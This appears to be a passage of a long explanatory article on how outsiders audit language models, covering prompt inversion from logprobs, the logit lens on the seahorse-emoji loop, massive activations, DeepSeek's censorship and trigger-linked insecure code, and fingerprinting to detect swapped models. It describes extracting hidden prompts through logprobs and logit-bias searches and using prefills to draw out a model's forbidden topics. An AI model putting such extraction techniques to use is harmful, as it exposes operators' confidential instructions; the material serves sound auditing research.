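An outsider who could recover a chat app's hidden instructions could check whether they caused a strange answer. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) showed that the probabilities of the next token contain a lot of information about the text before it. They trained a small model to reconstruct a prompt from the probabilities that Llama 2 7B gave to all 32,000 possible next tokens. It recovered 27% of unseen prompts exactly, and 23% with the chat version of Llama 2. Another small model, trained on text that the chat version had generated, recovered none.

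Much of the information is in the probabilities of unlikely tokens. In one experiment, when a word in a text was replaced with a synonym, the effect on the most likely next tokens faded with distance from the change, but small differences persisted across the rest of the distribution. Reconstruction was poor without nearly the whole table of probabilities, so a list of 20 tokens would be of little use.

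Morris and colleagues computed the probabilities from local weights, but they also simulated an API that returns no logprobs. At temperature 0, an outsider can search for the smallest logit bias that makes a given token the model's output. In the four-token example about France, a bias of 8 on " banana" produces " banana", a bias of 4 still produces " Paris", a bias of 6 produces " banana", and further halving of the interval closes in on 5. Ten requests narrow the answer to about a thousandth of the starting range. Covering all 32,000 tokens takes about 320,000 requests, which is still more efficient than sampling for the rare tokens.

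The text-based model failed because of a weakness in the model itself. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) compared the original method with a later one that uses only generated text, and with the paper's own method, which uses logprobs for many consecutive tokens.

| Method | Information used | Exact recoveries, Llama 2 Chat | Exact recoveries, Llama 2 |
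|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Probabilities for one token | 17% | 27% |
| Later text-based method | Generated text only | 21% | 41% |
| Nazir and colleagues | Logprobs for 32 to 64 tokens | 51% | 51% |

Morris and colleagues' version tuned for the chat model reached 23%, about level with the text-based method. So generated text can replace the probabilities for a single token, but not the logprobs for a long answer. Nazir and colleagues also reduced the number of logprobs an outsider has to collect. The model's last internal vector determines all the logits, so an outsider needs only about as many logprobs as that vector has entries. They estimate this at around 4,600 per generated token for GPT-3.5 Turbo, instead of 100,277.

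These methods have mostly recovered prompts like the ones they were trained on. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, tested both older methods on 500 synthetic company-style instructions, and neither recovered any exactly. The text-based method usually got close to the meaning, which might be enough for an outsider to tell whether an instruction caused a strange answer.

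### What a list of 20 tokens leaves out

All four findings come from open-weight models. An API that lists the 20 likeliest tokens would have been enough for Vogel's comparison, because " no" took nearly all the probability and " yes" must have come second. It would probably not have been enough for Zur and colleagues, since the 20 likeliest answers to a question about a favourite animal are unlikely to include "087". The list would still put an upper limit on a missing token's probability, which can't be higher than that of the last token listed.

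The book measurements need an API that returns logprobs for text the user supplies. If the API returns them only for text it generates, the outsider has to prefill the passage one token at a time, with a separate request for each. For *The Great Gatsby*, that means 27,000 passages of 50 tokens, or 1.35 million requests.

An outsider also can't see how a provider calculates the logprobs it returns. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, one user claimed that OpenAI computes its logprobs separately from the probabilities it uses for sampling, hides special tokens, and masks the probability of any sampled token that ranked below the top 20. The placeholder value in OpenAI's documentation supports the last claim, but nothing in the thread confirms the others. An outsider can check the reported probabilities of likely tokens by sampling. If the API reports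 30% for a token, about 300 of 1,000 answers should start with it, and a count outside 270 to 330 would be suspicious. For rare tokens, this check requires as much sampling as logprobs are supposed to replace.

### Probability and confidence

The user who started that thread used logprobs to judge a model's confidence in answers based on retrieved documents, and lost access to them after switching to a GPT-5 model. Many developers use logprobs this way, but logprobs measure how likely a token is to come next, not how likely a claim is to be true.

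The probability of one wording can understate how likely a model is to make a claim, because the same claim can be worded in many ways. In the *Great Gatsby* example, the exact passage had a probability of 14%, but Cooper and colleagues found two near-copies that brought the total to 36%. A model might also give " Paris" a probability of only 40% because its other likely answers begin with "The capital" or "It's". Adding up the probabilities of every acceptable wording is impractical, since a 50-token passage with a vocabulary of 32,000 can be changed by up to two tokens in more than a trillion ways.

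A token's probability also depends on things unrelated to the claim. In Vogel's tests without any injection, the probability of " yes" ranged from 0.020% to 3.296% depending on the rest of the prompt, a factor of about 160. In Zur and colleagues' tests, "cat" became the most likely favourite animal because the prompt mentioned the number 23. You can't tell from a single probability whether the model has evidence for an answer or the prompt has merely made certain words more likely.

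Comparisons are more reliable than single values. Vogel changed only the injection and kept the prompt the same, so the difference between the two probabilities measures the injection's effect, however the prompt's wording affected the baseline. Output probabilities alone can't explain why the injection had an effect.

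## What do activations let outsiders find and explain?

Vogel's injection test used the logits from Qwen's last layer. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also compute logits from earlier layers. Vogel did this in another 2025 post, *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?*, to explain a failure that people had noticed in chatbots.

### An emoji that Unicode lacks

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has no seahorse emoji. A proposal to add one failed in 2018, but the blog post *Long time no sea* reports that a forgotten set from before Unicode contained one. Many people are sure they have seen a seahorse emoji. In September 2025 users of X noticed that ChatGPT also answered yes when asked whether there is one. It then printed a different emoji, such as a horse, corrected itself, and printed another wrong one.

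Outsiders could notice this with only a chat window and confirm it cheaply through APIs. SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark* sends such questions to several models, and one round of 360 requests cost 61 cents.

The blog post *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes two possible reasons from Vogel for why models say that a seahorse emoji exists. Many people who wrote the training text may have believed it does, or the models may have generalized from the many other sea animals that have an emoji. Either would explain the wrong answer, but not why the models then print a horse emoji and take it back.

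For that, Vogel used the *logit lens*. The lens applies E_out, which the model itself uses only after its last layer, to the vector $h^{(\ell)}$ from an earlier layer $\ell$, usually after the rescaling step ("norm") that comes before the final multiplication:

$$z^{(\ell)} = E_{out}\,\mathrm{norm}\!\left(h^{(\ell)}\right)$$

The logit lens gives one score per vocabulary token, as if the model had stopped at layer $\ell$. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method for GPT-2 in *interpreting GPT*. According to *Logit Lens & Tuned Lens* on Oliver's Notes, early layers often decode to common words, middle layers to partial guesses, and late layers to the token the model finally produces.

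Vogel applied the lens to an open-weight Llama model at the point where it was about to print a seahorse emoji. In the middle layers, the vectors decoded to the words for a seahorse and a token for the bytes that begin many emoji, which indicates that an emoji is coming but not which one. The model produces existing emoji the same way, so a state that decodes as "horse" plus "emoji" ends as a horse emoji. Because there is no seahorse emoji, the last layers had no token for the combination, and the model printed a different emoji.

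The blog post *Is there a seahorse emoji?* reproduces an explanation, credited to Brian Huang, of why this happens at the final multiplication. The model builds something like the sum of "seahorse" and "emoji", and E_out converts it into whichever tokens match best. As a simplified example with invented values, suppose each vector has only three numbers, for "sea", "horse" and "emoji", and each emoji is a single token.

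| Token | Row in E_out | Logit if the vector is (0, 1, 1.5), a horse emoji | Logit if the vector is (0.9, 1, 1.5), a seahorse emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word " seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 1.5 | 2.4 |

A seahorse emoji with the row (1, 1, 1) would score 3.4, easily the highest. Without it, the horse leads the fish by only 0.1, so repeated attempts will produce both. The model then reads the chosen emoji as part of the text. If a horse appears where the text introduced a seahorse, a correction is a likely continuation.

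The lens output is evidence against a simpler explanation, that the model had learned to associate the word "seahorse" with the horse emoji. If it had, you would expect the middle layers to decode to a horse, without the sea. But Vogel's argument depends on reading the layers with the lens, which can mislead. The lens works well on GPT-2 but hardly at all on the similar GPT-Neo, where every layer before the last decodes to very unlikely tokens. A more elaborate version, the *tuned lens*, uses a trained translation to convert each layer's vectors to the form that the last layer uses before decoding them.

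An outsider could test this explanation directly by adding a row for a seahorse emoji to E_out, made from the rows of existing emoji, and seeing whether the model picks it and stops correcting itself. Like the lens, this test requires the weights. With text alone, an outsider could ask for other emoji that people wrongly expect to exist and check whether the same loop appears. If it did, that would support the explanation without showing what happens inside the model. The failure became famous through closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, but outsiders can't apply the lens to them, so the explanation for those models is inferred from Llama.

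Newer models are less consistent about whether a seahorse emoji exists. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, an informal poll on a software company's website, GPT-5.4 and four other models all answered no. In another of the company's polls, Grok 4.20 answered yes and gave a Unicode number that belongs to the bison emoji. One answer per model isn't enough to show how often any of them fails.

### Numbers thousands of times too large

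The seahorse failure was easy to see in a chat but hard to explain from the chat alone. Activations can also contain anomalies that never show up in ordinary text. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, measured activations in a range of open-weight models and found a handful that were far larger than the rest. They call an activation *massive* if it is larger than 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median.

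| Model | Largest activation | Second largest | Median | Largest divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 0.2 | about 13,000 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 781 | 0.4 | about 3,200 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 0.3 | about 24,000 |

A short sentence produces about 40,000 activations in each layer of LLaMA2-7B, and at most four of them are massive. These occur only in entries 1415 and 2533 of a token's vector, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly in the output of layer 2 and keep nearly the same values until layer 30. Their locations differ in other models. LLaMA2-13B has them only at the first token, while Mixtral also has them at words such as "and" and "of".

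Two of the four researchers worked at Meta, which makes Llama, so not all of them were outsiders to that model. But they relied on weights that anyone can download, and several of the models they studied, including Mixtral, come from other companies.

To test whether the numbers matter, the team set them to zero in the layer where they first appear and let the model carry on as usual. In a second test, the team replaced them with their average over 100 texts. It then measured the model's accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions and its *perplexity* on ordinary text. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the negative of the average logprob per token. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

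| Change | LLaMA2-7B, accuracy | LLaMA2-7B, perplexity | LLaMA2-13B, accuracy | LLaMA2-13B, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.95% | 5.47 | 71.94% | 4.88 |
| Set to zero | 36.75% | infinite | 37.50% | 5,729 |
| Set to their average | 68.94% | 5.47 | 71.92% | 4.88 |

Zeroing as few as four numbers left the model no better than guessing, which would score about 40% on these questions. Zeroing the same number of typical activations did no harm. The test with averages shows that the model needs the numbers to be there, but their exact values carry no information about the text and can be the same every time.

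Sun and colleagues link massive activations to *attention sinks*, which Xiao and colleagues described in 2023. An attention block scores every earlier position and uses a softmax to turn the scores into shares. Models give a surprisingly large share to the first token, whatever it is. Sun and colleagues found that in several models the other tokens with massive activations also draw attention. Their scores are slightly positive, while most other tokens' scores are negative. Suppose one token scores 1 and 100 others score −5. That token then receives 2.72 / (2.72 + 100 × 0.0067), or 80% of the attention. Its contribution is almost identical at every position, so the block in effect adds a constant.

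If models develop massive activations because they need such a constant, then a model that has one built in shouldn't develop them. To test this, the team trained three versions of GPT-2: a standard one, one with an extra dummy token at the start, and one with an extra trainable constant in each attention block. All three performed equally well, but only the version with the built-in constant had no massive activations. This is stronger evidence than the zeroing test because it changes the supposed cause, not only the activations. The team had the resources to do this only for a small GPT-2, so it doesn't show that larger models would behave the same way.

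*House of Cards* (2024) later traced massive activations to the inside of a feed-forward block in an early layer and to the weights that feed it. It also found that Mistral-7B is an exception to the rule about first tokens. Its massive activations appear at the first full stop, unless the text opens with the special start-of-sequence marker, in which case they appear at the marker. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) narrowed the cause to a single entry of the vector that enters the feed-forward block. The entry's position is fixed for each model. Once its value is extreme enough, the block's output approaches a quadratic function, in which doubling the input quadruples the output. This would explain how one layer can produce such large numbers.

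Massive activations can cause problems for people who run models themselves. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes how activations in Google's Gemma 3 exceeded the largest number that a common 16-bit format can hold, about 65,500. The software replaced them with infinity, which made the model's output unstable and spoiled further training. Someone running a model could come across massive activations this way without looking for them, but a customer of a hosted service would not, because the host chooses the number format.

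Noticing the pattern required access to the model's internals, because no amount of sampled text or logprobs would have revealed it. Recording activations was not strictly necessary, though. Before Sun and colleagues' work, other researchers had found an unusually large weight in one of LLaMA2-13B's normalization steps, and setting it to zero wrecked the model. That weight belongs to entry 2100, one of the two entries where the massive activations occur.

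### Topics that change DeepSeek's answers

DeepSeek-R1 is a *reasoning model*, which writes out a chain of thought before its answer. If DeepSeek's chat app won't discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the refusal could come from a filter or from the model itself. DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025, so outsiders can check by running the model without a filter.

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) try to list everything a model refuses to discuss, including topics nobody had thought to test. Their tool starts from the phrase "a sensitive topic" and prefills the model's response with text like "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes (1)", which the model continues with a list. The tool keeps the first ten items, removes duplicates, and has the model write six requests about each new topic. A topic counts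 as refused if at least half of the requests fail. The tool can then use each refused topic to start another list.

To check the method, the team ran it on Tulu 3, an open model whose developers published the 36 topics it learned to refuse or handle specially. The tool found 30 of them according to the paper's breakdown by category (the abstract gives 31). Asking the model directly what it refuses found 28 with fewer prompts, so the prefill added little in this test.

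The results were different for a 70-billion-parameter version of R1, made by further training Meta's Llama 3.3 on answers from the full R1. Direct questions revealed none of the topics that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party. With the prefill, the team found refusals about Taiwan, Tibet, human rights, censorship and COVID-19, among others. The original Llama 3.3 discussed these topics, so the refusals must have come from the later training.

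In a sample of 300 answers, 96% of the refusals followed an empty chain of thought, but so did many short, harmless answers. To test whether the empty reasoning causes the refusals, the team made the model skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, and it refused only three. So skipping the reasoning is not enough to make the model refuse.

Rager and colleagues still argue that empty reasoning makes refusal more likely. They compared the logits of "Sorry" and "Okay" at the start of the answer, and found that the gap was 3.43 times as large with empty reasoning as with normal reasoning. This ratio is harder to interpret than the three refusals in 100, because it doesn't show which word scored higher. If "Okay" scored higher with normal reasoning, as you might expect for a harmless question, a larger gap would mean that refusal had become less likely.

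In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike tested whether phrases irrelevant to a programming task affected the security of the code a model wrote. Its researchers ran the full 671-billion-parameter R1 and gave it 50 tasks, varying phrases in the instructions such as who the code was for and where the client was based. They tried 121 combinations of these phrases five times per task, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. Another language model judged whether the code had security flaws, and it agreed with a human on 91% of a sample of 85 answers.

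Without any added phrase, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code, compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The increase is 8 percentage points. CrowdStrike's figure of almost 50% is relative to the baseline.

This one comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Each combination produced 250 answers, so the Tibet figure represents 68 of them. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time, so three or four of the other 120 combinations would show one even if no phrase had any effect. But CrowdStrike also reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China), Uyghurs and Tibet. Luck is a less likely explanation when the politically sensitive phrases stand out as a group.

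The effect on refusals was much larger. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while the Western models CrowdStrike tested almost always complied. R1's reasoning in these cases often included a detailed plan and pieces of code, followed by a one-line refusal. In Rager and colleagues' tests, the reasoning was missing, so R1 and the smaller models derived from it can reach a refusal in more than one way.

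*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's reasoning with its answers on 99 topics that Chinese censors often target. In nearly every case, the reasoning contained more words related to the question than the answer did. This suggests that R1 withholds information, but reasoning is often longer than the answer, so some of the difference would appear on any topic.

Outsiders could have found most of this without handling the weights. They can count refusals and flawed code through any API, and the crawling tool needs only an API that accepts a prefill. The team also ran it this way on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, but notes that OpenAI, Google and xAI did not offer prefilling. An outsider can't rule out a filter through DeepSeek's own API, but can largely do so by using an independent host that runs the same weights. *R1dacted* (2025) used Microsoft's cloud service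 to send 10,030 politically sensitive prompts to DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training. V3 gave similar censored responses, but much less often than R1. This suggests that much of the behaviour comes from a later stage of R1's training, although a host can add filters of its own.

CrowdStrike needed the weights to conclude that the refusals are built into the model. People who can't run R1's 671 billion parameters can repeat the experiment on a smaller R1-derived model with similar biases. The cause of the flawed code is still conjecture. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code for particular groups. It suggests that political training may have taught the model negative associations with words like "Uyghurs", which then affected unrelated work. An outsider could test this on the open weights by recording the activations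 with and without the word, removing the difference, and checking whether the code improves. CrowdStrike examined only the model's text output, so its study shows that the weights produce the effect but not how.

Rager and colleagues changed one model's behaviour by rounding its weights. The American company Perplexity had retrained R1 to remove the censorship and published the result as R1 1776. In a 70-billion-parameter version at its normal 16-bit precision, the team found no refusals on politically sensitive topics. When they rounded the weights to 8 bits, which saves memory, the model refused ten groups of topics and again skipped its reasoning. Perplexity's API showed similar censorship. An engineer there confirmed that the company had evaluated the unrounded version but was serving customers the rounded one, and Perplexity fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

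## How do outsiders find that a model is not the one its provider names?

Perplexity confirmed the mismatch with its rounded model, but outsiders can't count on other companies to do the same. A host can round a model's weights, swap in a cheaper model at busy times, or update a model without telling anyone. A developer can also start from another company's model and publish the resulting weights as its own work.

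Outsiders look for a *fingerprint*, a measurable property that copies of a model share and other models lack. The fingerprint must survive further training if they are tracing a model's ancestry, but even a small update should change it if they are checking for unannounced updates.

### Glitch tokens and the Instruct models

In early 2023 OpenAI's API offered *base models*, trained only to predict text, alongside "Instruct" models that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. The names could mislead people about which base model an Instruct model came from. For example, text-davinci-002 came from code-davinci-002, not from davinci.

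In *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct*, a researcher who writes as janus tried to match the models using glitch tokens. The approach came from John David Pressman, who argued that a model's answers to unfamiliar input depend on its particular weights and are not noise. Training barely changes a glitch token's row in the embedding matrix, so janus expected models that started from the same random values to misread the token in the same way.

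Differences between the largest models were visible in their output. When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", code-davinci-002 often returned "distribute" or "disperse". According to *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?*, ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 reliably returned "distribute", and text-davinci-002 reliably returned "disperse".

The smaller base models gave such varied answers that janus couldn't see a pattern, and lowering the temperature didn't help. So janus found a token that each Instruct model strongly favoured after a prompt containing " SolidGoldMagikarp", then read that token's logprob in five base models.

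| Instruct model | Favoured token | Its probability | Most likely in | Next most likely in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | "Re" | 24.4% | ada, 0.296% | davinci, 0.204% |
| text-babbage-001 | "An" | 65.2% | babbage, 0.461% | code-davinci-002, 0.186% |
| text-curie-001 | "Go" | 11.9% | curie, 2.790% | code-davinci-002, 0.007% |
| text-davinci-002 | "dis" | 99.99% | code-davinci-002, 32.0% | davinci, 0.037% |
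| text-davinci-003 | "dist" | 99.8% | code-davinci-002, 32.7% | ada, 0.057% |
| text-davinci-001 | "inc" | 67.2% | babbage, 0.016% | code-davinci-002, 0.007% |

The match for curie is convincing because "Go" was almost 400 times as likely in base curie as in any other base model. The match for ada is weak because base ada's lead was small and one of the five models has to come first. But if the rankings were random, the chance of all three small Instruct models matching the base model of the same name would be only 1 in 125.

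janus reported no match for text-davinci-001, although "inc" was about 2.5 times as likely in babbage as in the runner-up. That is the same ratio that supported the match for text-babbage-001. The names probably helped janus decide which result to believe, and the ratio alone would have produced one false match. Nor did janus find a match for davinci-instruct-beta. A commenter recommended measuring how often the method fails on models whose ancestry is known.

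Sampling could have replaced the logprobs for curie, because about 110 answers would probably include a "Go". For ada, though, it would take about 46,000 answers from each model to tell 0.296% from 0.204%.

### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, the head of a startup called HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, which he described as a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and the world's top open-source model. People could download weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, or use a hosted API. The Decoder's *World's best open source model falls short of promised performance* (2024) reported that the comparison service Artificial Analysis had found that Reflection 70B scored below Llama 3.1 70B. Shumer said there had been problems uploading the weights.

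Outsiders could now compare the downloaded model with the API. In a discussion that gileneo (2024) opened on the model's Hugging Face page, one user had run the weights locally and couldn't reproduce the strange answers that others had received from the API. He thought this cleared the model. Another replied that it was further evidence against the API, which was accused of running a different model. In a second discussion opened by gileneo, a user listed reasons to think that this other model was Anthropic's Claude, including how the API tokenized text, how it handled a "META" tag, a system message it had revealed, and its answers to questions about its identity.

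A model's claim about its own identity is weak evidence, because a model trained on text written by Claude may also call itself Claude. Tokenization is better evidence, because further training normally leaves the tokenizer unchanged, so a model built from Llama should split text as Llama does. An outsider can see the splits without logprobs by asking the model to write a long word, capping the answer at a few tokens and noting where it stops. They can then compare the splits with those of Llama's published tokenizer.

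Glaive, the company that had supplied the training data, published a post-mortem about a month later. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) reports that Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, had found a bug that inflated some of the original scores. One maths score fell from 79.7% to 70.8%. He confirmed that some of the odd answers were reproducible but denied that the API had used Claude.

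Chaudhary also released weights, training data and code. A Reddit user objected that he could have used the month to train a new model that sometimes claims to be Claude. The release lets outsiders check the published model, but not what Glaive's server was running in early September. The mismatch between the API and the first download is well supported, while the claim that the API served Claude depends on answers that users saved.

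### Testing a host against the published weights

Users compared screenshots in the Reflection case. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for this kind of comparison. The outsider sends the same prompts to the API and to a copy of the published weights, samples several answers from each, and uses a *two-sample test* to check whether both sets could have come from one distribution.

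Two answers from the same model usually differ, so the test compares the amount of disagreement. Let $k$ be the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt agree. The test statistic, a version of the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), is

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\,\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

where $\bar{k}_{PP}$ is the average agreement between two reference answers, $\bar{k}_{QQ}$ the average between two API answers, and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ the average between one of each. If both sets come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and the result is near zero.

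Suppose the reference answers are "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the API's are "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". The two answers in each pair share two words, and answers from different pairs share half a word on average, so the MMD is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. To judge whether 3 is large, the tester regroups the four answers into pairs and recalculates. There are only three ways to pair them, including the original, and they give 3, 0 and −3. A value of at least 3 would turn up a third of the time by chance, so the test can't show that the models differ. With ten answers on each side, there are 92,378 ways to split them, enough for the test to detect a real difference.

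Gao and colleagues first tried the test on changes they had made themselves. With 25 prompts and ten answers per prompt, it typically had a 77% chance of detecting that they had rounded a model's weights or added a watermark to its output, though it missed rounding to 16 bits much more often. When they replaced one model with another, the test detected every swap except those within the Llama family, which it detected about three-quarters of the time.

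They then tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies that offered four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision weights and the 16-bit version, which many hosts use. Eleven of the 31 failed. The test had a false-alarm rate of 1%, so chance alone would produce fewer than one failure on average. Each audit cost under a dollar.

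Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity may still have been using Meta's weights but sampling at a lower temperature than the user requested, which would make its outputs less varied. In one example from Gao and colleagues, all three of Perplexity's continuations of a passage about a book of interviews give the publisher as St. Martin's Press and the year as 1988, while the reference answers vary.

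Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this and states that Together learned of the results only when they became public. Anyone can rerun the test, because the team published its code and the Llama weights are public.

### One letter, every hour

An outsider can check whether an API has *changed* without reference weights, by comparing its current answers with its earlier ones. The check has to be cheap because nobody knows when a change will come, so it must be run repeatedly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) does this by sending the single letter "x" and requesting one token of output with its logprobs.

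Even an unchanged model returns slightly different logprobs each time, because companies process many requests together and on different machines. The team therefore collects several responses before and after a point in time, averages each token's logprob, and calculates

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{\,\text{before}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{after}}\right|$$

where $\bar{a}_i$ is the average logprob of token $i$ and $n$ is the number of tokens that appeared on any of the lists. If " Paris" moved from −0.18 to −0.30 and " Lyon" from −2.18 to −1.90, $S$ would be 0.20. Shuffling the responses, as in the MMD test, shows how often chance would produce such a value.

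The team made 290 altered versions of five open-weight models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding noise. The table compares three methods by their *AUC*, the probability that a method gives a higher score to an altered model than to an unaltered one. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | Information used | AUC | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs for one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
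| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | Short answers | 0.878 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' test | Sampled text | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. Logprob tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but all three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute and changes the weights much less.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI. All but three affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. These models made up most of the sample, but even allowing for that, they changed about four times as often as the endpoints of OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure.

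The team could not confirm the changes. Of the providers it contacted, xAI and Fireworks did not respond, and Lambda and Nebius would not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. To avoid false alarms, the team counted a change only if $S$ was above 1, meaning the tokens' probabilities had shifted by a factor of 2.7 on average. This threshold would have missed most updates as small as those in the laboratory tests, so 37 could be an undercount.

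Logprobs show that something changed but not what, so a suspected change may not be a new model. At one endpoint on a service called Chutes, the tokens' names changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer.

### Pangu and Qwen

If both models are open-weight, an outsider can compare their weights. On 4 July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper claiming that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE was derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which has many alternative feed-forward blocks and uses only a few of them for each token. Developers can make such a model by *upcycling* an ordinary one, which means copying its weights and training further.

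Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, calculated the standard deviation of the entries in each of the four weight matrices in every layer's attention block. For each type of matrix, this gives a curve from the first layer to the last. They then correlated the curves of two models. The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

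The statistic can be high for unrelated models, because a correlation ignores scale and compares only the shape of the curves. Suppose the standard deviations in five layers are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in one model and 10, 11, 13, 14 and 16 in another. The correlation is 0.99 because both curves rise steadily. In the paper's comparison, models within the Qwen family scored up to 0.9, which the team attributes to shared infrastructure and methods. Similar training methods might therefore explain much of a high score without any copying.

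Yoon and colleagues also compared models known to be derived from one another. The curves stayed almost identical after Nvidia fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, and similar after Alibaba upcycled a small Qwen model. But they also cite Pangu as proof that the fingerprint survives training on 13 trillion tokens, which is circular because it assumes that Pangu started from Qwen.

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, tested the statistic on a benchmark of models with known origins. With the cut-off set to flag 1% of unrelated pairs, it flagged 99.2% of related ones. The method gives a score, not the probability that a particular match arose by chance.

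Their own method gives such a probability. The order of the columns in an embedding matrix is arbitrary, so column 17 in one model would not be expected to correspond to column 17 in another unless one model started from the other's weights. The method takes the rows for tokens that both vocabularies contain and calculates the rotation that best maps one model's rows onto the other's. If this rotation leaves the columns almost in place, or only reorders them, the models are almost certainly related. The method classified every pair in the benchmark correctly. An outsider can run it on Pangu and Qwen without running either model.

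Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day, saying that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). The accusers had also pointed to an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's published code (zhangxinyue, 2025). Huawei replied that it had properly licensed and marked all open-source components (The Decoder, *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*). The notice is evidence that Huawei reused code, which is common, but it is weak evidence of where the weights came from. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, and the dispute stayed unresolved.

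### Solar and GLM

A similar dispute began on 1 January 2026, when Ko Suk-hyun, the head of the Korean startup Sionic AI, claimed that Solar Open 100B derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Digital Today's *Upstage unveils in-house LLM Solar Open 100B as open source* reported that Solar's developer, Upstage, had described it as built from scratch. Solar was an entry in a South Korean government programme for independent models, and the programme was about to eliminate one of its five teams.

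Ko compared the two models' weights for LayerNorm, a step that rescales a model's vectors and has one weight per entry. He reported a cosine similarity of 0.99 out of a possible 1 (KoreaTechDesk gives 96.8%).

The statistic does match unrelated models. LayerNorm weights are mostly positive and close together, so any two sets point in roughly the same direction. If two unrelated sets both have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, their cosine similarity is about

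$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}$$

Two independent sets of values, each with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, have a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Subtracting the mean from each set first would bring it down to about 0. *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, a later analysis by Ko's company, also concluded that 0.99 means nothing without a baseline from other pairs of models.

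Upstage held a public verification meeting in Seoul. According to Digital Today, the company explained that it had used parts of an open-source Hugging Face codebase to make Solar easier to run, and had since corrected the licence wording. Solar's weights were public, so anyone could check the similarity claim, and Ko's company later corrected it.

### When the API returns only text

Weight comparisons don't work on a closed model, and most hosts don't return logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and only 164 returned logprobs.

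Text alone is enough to detect a swapped model but usually not a slightly altered one. In the same team's experiments, Gao and colleagues' test reliably detected missing weights only when half of them were gone, while the logprob method detected the loss of a thousandth. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tries to narrow this gap using only the first token of the answer. A prompt whose two most likely first tokens are almost equally probable would suit such a test, because a tiny change to the weights could change which one is more likely.

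A text-based comparison still needs a reference, and for a closed model that has to be the developer's own API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited "shadow APIs" this way. These are unofficial services that claim to offer models such as GPT-5. It combined Gao and colleagues' test with LLMmap, a tool that sends a model a fixed set of questions and matches its answers to those of known models. Both methods flagged one service's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini as different from OpenAI's.

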